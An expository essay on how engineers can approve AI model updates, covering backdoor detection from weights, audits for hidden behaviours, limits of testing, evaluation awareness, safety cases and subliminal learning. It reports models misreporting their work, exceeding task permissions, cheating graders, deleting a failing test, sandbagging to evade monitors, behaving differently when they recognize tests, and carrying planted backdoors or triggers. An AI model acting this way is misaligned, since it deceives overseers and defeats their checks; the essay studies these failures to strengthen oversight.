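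In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that describers generalize badly partly because they have too few models to learn from. A describer trained on 520 models had seen each about 18 times after 300 training steps and had largely memorized them. The researchers created more examples by averaging the weights of two models and combining their descriptions. The averaged model tends to have some of each one's behaviour. On models trained to conceal what they had learned, the share of answers that correctly identified the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. In the hardest group, the gain was only 0.36 points. Averaging can only recombine behaviours already in the training set.

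### How much text a set of weights gives up

Correctly identifying an update's topic falls far short of fully describing the update. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole documents from adapters. The documents were skills, which are written instructions for a task such as reviewing code, that a developer had converted into an adapter.

Analyzing the adapter's weights as data revealed surprisingly little. Matching an adapter to its document was evidently much easier than working out what the document said. One program matched all 37 test adapters to the right documents in a collection of 237. But when the researchers trained a model to translate the weights into text, the weights contributed only about one bit of information about the document's contents.

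Running the adapter gave better results. With the adapter attached to its original model and a small trained writer on top, the model reproduced 39% to 44% of a document's key instructions. With the wrong adapter, this fell below 2%, so the information came from the adapter. But about 39% of what the model wrote had no support in the original document, and an engineer without that document could not tell which parts were unsupported.

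Those adapters had learned to store the text of the document. When an adapter had learned only from answers that followed the instructions, the trained writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions. Swadha and colleagues consider this the more common case in practice, and it is closer to the weekly update, which learns from corrected conversations. For such adapters, the researchers had more success with an AI agent that ran the original and adapted models on real tasks and wrote down how they differed. In a simulated household, another copy of the model given the agent's instructions gained 58% to 71% of the improvement the adapter had provided.

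Other researchers have tried to detect a backdoor from the weights of a single model, without a predecessor for comparison. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model on tiny networks without backdoors to answer questions about their weights, such as whether some parts had stopped working. They then tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with a standard backdoor. In 93% of random pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, the backdoored network scored as more suspicious. The figure fell to 81% with a mixture of backdoors. These networks have about 2,000 parameters each, while Qwen3.5-4B has roughly two million times as many, and Kabra and colleagues describe scaling up as the main unsolved problem.

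### AuditBench

An engineer would probably use several inspection tools, perhaps by giving them to an AI agent and asking it to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much different tools help such an agent.

Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the experiments above. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 versions.

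The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any was right. They ran 16 investigations for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
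| Many varied prompts for the model to write as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only what the model writes. A second language model writes a varied set of prompts, and the tool returns every prompt with its answer. The same techniques gave no benefit when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the improvement came from the variety and number of prompts.

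White-box tools, which look inside the model, did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. Some of these tools produced useful clues when the researchers tested them on their own, but the agent often failed to benefit. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent used the tools too little, could not separate the useful clues from the noise, or did not turn a clue into the right guess. A human engineer could make the same mistakes with a list that contains "whale", "the" and "who", which needs much more interpretation than an answer that flatters the user.

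The black-box result does not show how well model diffing works, because none of the white-box tools compared the model with its predecessor. Kocher and colleagues gave their list of raised tokens to a different agent, which could also question both versions of the model. That agent identified the subject of the training more accurately with the list than with the results of an activation comparison. The black-box result is still a strong reason to combine inspection with tests of behaviour before release.

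The success rates also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared for models that were trained on conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages a model, for example by making it repeat itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 small models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Narrow training can also make inspection easier by leaving unusually obvious traces in the activations. Success rates on test models with these side effects may therefore be lower or higher than they would be on a deployed model.

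### After a clean inspection

Suppose the engineer runs her tools on the weekly update and finds nothing suspicious. How much this should reassure her depends on how often the tools miss a bad update and how often they flag a good one.

Kabra and colleagues' detector shows the calculation, if one imagines that it worked on full-sized models. At one setting, it flagged 94% of networks with the standard backdoor and 20% of clean ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 updates contain a backdoor:

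| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 updates with a backdoor | 94 | 6 |
| 9,900 clean updates | 1,980 | 7,920 |

A clean inspection lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to 6 in 7,926, or about 1 in 1,300. An alarm would be much less informative, since fewer than one in 20 flagged updates would contain a backdoor. An engineer who kept getting false alarms might start to ignore them.

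Now suppose the author uses a kind of backdoor that the detector flags only 20% of the time, the same rate at which it flags clean updates. Then 80 backdoored updates and 7,920 clean ones pass, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is still 1 in 100. The engineer sees the same clean result in both cases, so she cannot tell from the result alone whether it is strong evidence that the update is clean or no evidence at all.

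Better tools will reduce this problem but cannot remove it. As Petrowitsch and colleagues note, theoretical work has shown that an author can in principle make some planted behaviours undetectable.

If the inspection serves as the test in a checked endorsement, the update's author must not control anything the inspection depends on other than the update itself. The weight comparison meets this condition fairly well, because the predecessor and the lens can both come from the company, leaving the update as the only untrusted input. A describer runs on the updated model, so the update influences its own description, and the engineer needs a separate reason to trust that description.

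After a clean inspection, she can conclude that the update probably has no strong effect of the kinds her tools have previously found in similar models. If she also wrote down the expected changes beforehand and found them near the top of the list, she has some evidence that the training worked as intended. She cannot conclude that the update has no hidden behaviour, and she has learned little about rare triggers or about anything that makes up a tiny share of the training data.

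The company can find out how often its inspections miss something. It could plant harmless behaviours in copies of past updates, mix these with untouched copies, and give them all to the engineer without telling her which are which. If she found the planted behaviour in nine out of ten of the altered copies, she would know how far to trust a clean result for that kind of change when it made up the same share of the training data.

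## Can tests stand in for reading?

AI companies regularly release models whose weights nobody can read, and they decide whether to release them mainly by how they behave in tests. Bad behaviour in a test is often enough to reject a model, but good behaviour supports approval only as far as the tests resemble how customers will use the model. That resemblance is hard to establish because newer models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

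### What approvers look at before a release

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long document about the model's safety that presents several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Answers to difficult conversations based on real use | OpenAI |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals | OpenAI |
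| Resistance to prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in text the model reads | OpenAI and Gray Swan, a testing company |
| Respect for restrictions, and honesty about its own work | OpenAI, with further alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research |
| Behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI | OpenAI |
| How well people can monitor its written reasoning | OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute |

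OpenAI trained Astra, built most of the tests and decided to release it, so one company was the author, main tester and approver. Before most of OpenAI's staff could use Astra as a coding agent, it had to pass a set of "blocking" alignment evaluations, a step that resembled a checked endorsement.

An approver who relies on test scores also relies on someone having run the tests correctly. Nineteen days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

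Anthropic works similarly. In its system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, it discussed the release decision and wrote that testing had informed the deployment. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it also held trials with experts. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

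Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological danger. thezvi agrees, but asks what test result would have shown that it had. A checked endorsement needs a test with a stated passing condition. A company that decides what counts as passing after seeing the scores can still use them in its judgement, but is not bound by them.

### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

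On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do without checking back.

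The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions that the model gave up less often on hard tasks. But it also tried to use external tools when that could create safety risks.

OpenAI could refuse the model without understanding its weights. An approver needs only to see an artifact do something unacceptable to refuse it, but approval depends on what the artifact will do in situations nobody has tried. Wrongly refusing a model also has different consequences from wrongly approving one, since the first delays a product and the second gives customers a faulty model.

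OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, within two months and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Misleading reports had been one of the two reasons for refusing GPT-6.1. The two decisions may still be consistent, because GPT-6.2 may report its work much better than GPT-6.1 did, but outsiders cannot check whether they are, because Jain described the required standard without giving a number.

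### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the engineer tries the weekly update on 3,000 conversations and finds no failures. Let p be the chance that a single use fails. If the trials are independent, the chance that all 3,000 succeed is (1 − p)^3000. She can work out how large p would have to be for such a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001
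```

If more than about one use in 1,000 (0.1%) failed, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

If a model is used a million times a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but her test cannot rule out 1,000.

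| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Up to about 1 |

A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the 3,000 conversations consist of 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the model handles every wording of a question alike, she has effectively run 100 trials and the bound is 3%. The calculation also assumes she notices every failure. If her grading program catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

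Above all, it assumes that the trials resemble deployment. She can't ensure this by drawing them at random from the updated model's conversations, because those conversations haven't happened yet.

Even with a perfect sample of ordinary customers, the bound would not cover an attacker, who chooses his messages in order to cause a failure. In OpenAI's tests of hostile instructions in outside text, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. An attacker can try more than once, however. If his attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is:

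```
before:   1 − 0.9623^100 ≈ 0.98
Astra:    1 − 0.9979^100 ≈ 0.19
```

This is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker would still succeed about one time in five. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from each failed attempt. For jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget.

A hidden trigger phrase is the extreme case. Three thousand ordinary conversations would almost certainly not contain it, so the update would pass, but the update's author could use the phrase to make the model fail every time.

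Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Replaying real conversations

Many tests are not meant to resemble ordinary use. The difficult conversations in the Astra card come from cases that OpenAI's earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Such a test is useful for comparing two models, because both will make enough mistakes to show a difference, but it can't be used to estimate how many customers will get a bad answer.

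Rates also vary widely with the choice of scenarios. Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. It found a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the same model cheated about 30% of the time in a different set of tests for similar behaviour. Both figures may be correct for their scenarios, but neither shows how often Opus 5.5 cheats when paying customers use it.

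The format of a test also matters. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that results can change when a test uses multiple-choice questions instead of open ones, and that a model may handle a user's first message well but respond badly by the fifth.

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and replayed them with the new model. OpenAI applied this idea to Astra in a simulation with internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

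The rule of three gives a much tighter bound with 54,000 tasks. If a kind of failure never occurred in them, its rate would probably be below 56 in a million. But this applies only to tasks like those OpenAI's own staff set. The public may ask for quite different things, and people may use a better model for work they never gave the old one.

The engineer could replay last month's customer conversations in the same way. An outside tester usually couldn't, because such conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally lack access to this kind of evidence. The tests that best resemble deployment therefore tend to come from the company that made the model, so an approver who wants independent evidence has to accept less realistic tests.

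### The held-out test as a password

A held-out test is one whose contents the author is not supposed to have seen. When the engineer uses such a test to decide whether to deploy an update, the program has the same structure as the password checker:

```
t := endorse(update)
if t answers the held-out questions correctly then live := t
```

The test corresponds to the password, and the update to the guess. A correct guess is evidence about the user because he could not have copied the stored password into it. Similarly, passing the test is evidence about the update only if the update's author could not have used the contents of the test.

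If a company labels both the test and the update as confidential to its staff, an author can pass a test he has never seen, like the customer who got an internal record copied into the training data. Transparent endorsement blocks this approval because he cannot read the update he influenced.

The comparison with a password fails when the author knows the test questions, because that knowledge should not let him pass the way a password lets a user log in. Transparent endorsement allows authors to use anything they can read, so it offers no protection if they can read the test.

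| How the test reached the update | Could the author read the test? | Does transparent endorsement block the approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline copied it from a confidential folder | No | Yes |
| An author who had seen it wrote training examples to match | Yes | No |
| It was on the public web, and the training data included that page | Yes | No |

A held-out test therefore needs two protections. An ordinary confidentiality label has to stop everyone who influences the update from reading the test, and transparent endorsement has to stop them from using it without reading it. For the weekly update, the company would have to store the test where neither the pipeline nor its operators could access it.

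Making a test public can make it less useful. In the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real faults in published software, and tests check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit showing that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. These flaws make the contamination worse, because a model may need to match details of the original fix to pass, which gives an unfair advantage to models that saw the fix in training. The share of flawed tests is probably lower in the rest of the benchmark, since the auditors picked problems that models found hard.

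OpenAI took some precautions against this with Astra. One of its jailbreak tests uses a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models, and half of the prompts came from a model that had not helped produce the training data. OpenAI also built some of its alignment tests after training Astra. These tests cannot have leaked into Astra's training, although they can leak into the next version's.

Even a secret test loses value with repeated use, because each result reveals a little about it. A password prompt has the same weakness, which is why many systems lock an account after a few wrong guesses. Suppose a bad update has a 5% chance of passing, and the pipeline keeps submitting new ones until one passes. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one bad update passes is:

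```
1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64
```

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model and train it further. If the tests that led OpenAI to shelve the model also guide the new training, a later pass on those tests will be weaker evidence than a first pass would have been.

Training toward a test can still do good. OpenAI built tests from incidents in which a model had misbehaved during long tasks, and found that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. The company could train on old incidents and keep some recent ones for the final test, which could give the engineer both a safer model and a test it wasn't trained on.

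### Models that recognize a test

Even when the questions are kept secret, a model may recognize from the artificial situation that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures from Anthropic's reviews of its models' internal activity during automated audits. The table gives the share of transcripts in which the reviewers linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made.

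| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

An approver can't find all of these cases by reading the model's written reasoning. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always state its awareness. Signs of awareness also increased from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the card that thezvi quotes.

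The figures show how common the awareness is, but as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. An approver needs that estimate to correct a test score.

Two recent experiments tried to measure the effect. peralice put Anthropic's models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the situation was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% instead of 57%. peralice calls the results very tentative, as the work took a couple of days and this comparison used one artificial situation.

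peralice also came close to dismissing real cheating as a fault in the grading. Fable 5.2's descriptions of its own solutions were convincing, but some gave numbers that differed from those in its code.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model respects a warning it comes across during a long task. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested.

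A wrong guess about the purpose of the test may explain much of the gap:

| What the model's reasoning gave as the purpose | Share of attempts that respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting hostile instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has some reason to ignore it. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told the models they were being tested, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or wrong purpose of the test shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are too few to show how general the effect is.

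Either kind of gap invalidates the failure-rate bound. Suppose an update fails in 1 of 1,000 conversations when it recognizes a test, and in 20 of 1,000 when it does not. It recognizes 80% of the engineer's test conversations, and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests:

```
failures per 1,000 tests:      0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 =  4.8
failures per 1,000 real uses:  0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1
```

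The real failure rate is nearly four times what she measures. Running more tests would make her estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate. She also can't correct her results by a standard factor, because Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, while OpenAI's six models did worse in the test than in real use.

Some models can also hide an ability on purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the company's monitors, the model managed to underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI did not report that the model does this of its own accord, but the result still makes a low score on a test of dangerous abilities less reassuring.

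OpenAI expects models to recognize tests more often. According to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), a test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and models can also recognize replays of real conversations, for example when a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers.

OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for failures. Those agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated records. Such a search can give an approver grounds to refuse even if the model recognizes most tests, because one confirmed failure is enough. It cannot measure how often the model fails, because the agents look for the worst cases and do not sample ordinary ones.

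Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. The company with the weekly update could do the same by comparing each past update's test results with its record among customers. After a year it would have about 50 comparisons, but they would help it judge the next update only if that update recognized tests about as often as the earlier ones did.

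### How far medicines are a precedent

Medicine offers a good defence of approval by testing. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Regulators approve such drugs because patients who took them in trials did better than similar patients who did not. If regulators had insisted on understanding how every drug works first, many people would have gone without effective treatment.

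The engineer can copy the central feature of a drug trial, the comparison with a control group. Her comparison can be closer than a trial's because she can give the same 3,000 conversations to last week's model and to the updated one, while a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it at once. Any difference then comes from the update or from randomness in the answers. She can also repeat the test as often as she likes without putting a patient at risk.

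But a model may recognize a test and behave differently because of it, which a drug cannot do. In drug trials, researchers often conceal who is getting the real drug from patients and doctors, whose expectations can affect the results, but they don't have to conceal anything from the drug itself.

Trial results also stay valid longer in medicine. Every tablet has nearly the same composition, and human biology changes slowly, so a trial that takes several years can support decades of prescribing. The engineer's test covers one update, which the company will replace a week later, too soon for anyone to run a long trial. Attackers also study a public model for weaknesses, a problem few drugs face.

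Drug companies usually pay for their own trials, so they too produce much of the evidence about their products. But a regulator outside the company can demand the data and refuse approval. OpenAI itself made the decisions about both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. A lawsuit by Florida's attorney general could change this. According to Asianet Newsable, he has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks.

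Drug regulators also expect to learn more after approval. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, when a longer trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. AI researchers have started to do similar work on models in use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the researchers' own organization, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

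The company could also release the update to 1% of its customers first. With a million uses a day, that would give it 10,000 real uses daily, which would resemble full deployment far better than any simulation. If none of the first day's uses failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03%. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, about ten uses would fail that day instead of 1,000. But the company would have to notice those failures, and a customer who gets a plausible but wrong answer about a refund may never complain.

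## Can people approve a training process or a proof instead?

An approver who cannot read an artifact may still be able to read a description of how its author made it, or a short statement of what it must do, with a mathematical proof that it does. Regulators and programmers already use both substitutes, mostly for things much simpler than a language model.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

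Software that reads medical scans raises the same difficulty as the weekly update, because its manufacturer may want to retrain it more often than a regulator can review it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts predetermined change control plans. As Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains, the manufacturer submits the plan with its first application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer may later make the planned changes without applying again.

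According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact. The method covers the data, the retraining and the score a new version must reach. The impact assessment also has to consider how the modifications affect one another, which reviewers of separate code changes easily miss.

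Suppose a program flags possible bleeding on head scans. Its plan allows retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided the new version finds at least 95% of bleeds and clears at least 90% of healthy patients.

| Later version | What the manufacturer may do |
|---|---|
| Finds 96%, clears 91% | Install it without a new application |
| Finds 97%, clears 88% | Not install it, because it fails the agreed test |
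| Also looks for tumours | Apply again, because the plan does not include this use |
| Passes, but the manufacturer changed the retraining method | Apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

The plan works like a checked endorsement whose test the FDA has approved in advance. The FDA does not review each new version before it reaches patients, but the manufacturer cannot lower the passing score after seeing the results. The manufacturer still runs the test, so the FDA depends on it to follow the plan honestly.

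This suits a device with one narrow job. Doctors can usually find out whether a patient was bleeding, so a score of 95% has a clear meaning. The company with the weekly update could write a similar plan, but a plan to "improve the answers to customers" would permit almost any change in the model's behaviour. A useful plan would have to be much narrower. For example, it could allow only corrections to answers about delivery times and require answers on other subjects to stay the same within a stated margin.

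### Making a case for a training run

A safety case covers the process more broadly. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

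In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts it scores well. OpenAI called full safety cases a distant goal and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

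The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that people and AI agents would check the training data, and graders would penalize models that exploit gaps in a task. These graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI would store the agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them, and a monitoring system would pause a run before it caused harm.

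Several senior people would review the case, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that each reviewer could veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the case in their performance reviews.

The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already in use, and said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The company added that these requirements slow its releases.

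Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialize in safety engineering, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most proposals for AI safety cases try to justify a finished model at the moment of deployment. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument. A developer who only tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has skipped most of that argument. Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods those industries used.

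They also found a proposed case in which evidence supported the claim directly, with no argument in between. The weekly update shows why the missing step matters:

```
claim:      the update will not promise refunds that the policy forbids
evidence:   reviewers removed every such promise from the training data
argument:   a model that has not seen such promises will not make them
```

Writing the argument down lets a reader see that it is weak, because a model can promise a refund even if that promise never appeared in its training data.

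AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers who do a safety case properly gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that a bad safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. The reply is fair, but a team that wants its run approved still has reason to look for favourable evidence from the first day. OpenAI addresses this in its guidelines by asking for dissents and pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how.

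In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes a safety case with a few dozen small claims. For each of nine ways the model might cause harm, his team wrote a couple of pages arguing that the risk was low. An executive can read all of that in an afternoon, but it covers only the dangers the team thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi raises the same worry about OpenAI's guidelines and doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

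A company can also ask auditors to check the process. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of models, the surrounding systems, and a company's governance, such as who may stop a release. They judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest and cost the most to renew, while findings about governance last longest. That makes process audits attractive to a company that ships every week. But governance findings last because they concern the company, and an individual update can be dangerous even when the company's rules are still sound.

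### What a training record can establish

All these arrangements rely on an accurate record of the training, known as its provenance. For the weekly update, the record would contain the information an integrity label needs: the original model, the conversations, the corrected answers, the training program and its settings, and every person and AI system that contributed.

The company can protect the record with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from each file. If someone later changes one character of the training data, the fingerprint no longer matches. But a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the original record was true, because an author could train on one dataset and submit the fingerprint of another.

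Repeating the training would confirm where a model's weights came from if it produced exactly the same weights. Large runs rarely do so, because many processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding slightly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces checks that need less computation. The trainer commits in advance to the random choices in the run and saves copies of the model along the way. An inspector can then repeat selected stretches and test whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data it is supposed to have just seen. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack that earlier research had described, though someone may devise new ones.

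A good record is especially useful after something goes wrong. According to IT之家, OpenAI asks in its guidelines for a way to find every later use of a misaligned model's output, including data it generated and answers it graded. With such a record, the company would know which updates to withdraw if the AI system that corrects the weekly conversations turned out to be faulty.

Establishing what the training taught the model is much harder. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an agreement under which six people from the testing organization Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI. Among other things, they will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. They will receive saved copies of models, relevant training data and records of interventions in the training. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential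 evidence from their published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will still have to use these records and its own tests to work out what the models learned.

### Numbers that carry a liking for owls

Approving a training process makes most sense if harmless-looking data produces a harmless model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported an exception in *Subliminal Learning*.

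Researchers instructed a copy of OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a second copy of the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

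The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher model that earlier training had made malicious. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Neither the researchers nor the language models they asked to look for the trait found it in the numbers.

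A tiny model shows how this can happen. It multiplies the two numbers in its input by two weights and adds the results. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then acquires a trait:

```
starting weights:              (0, 0)
teacher with the trait:        (1, 2)

number task, input (1, 1):     teacher answers 3, student answers 0
student after one step:        0.5 × 3 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

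owl question, input (0, 1):    teacher answers 2, student now answers 1.5
```

The 0.5 is the size of the training step and the 3 is the student's error. Training only on the number task moved the student most of the way toward the teacher's answer about owls, because the two tasks share a weight. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if both models start from the same weights, one small enough step of imitation on any input cannot move the student away from the teacher.

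The teacher and student must start from the same model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the effect depended mainly on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens, and that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

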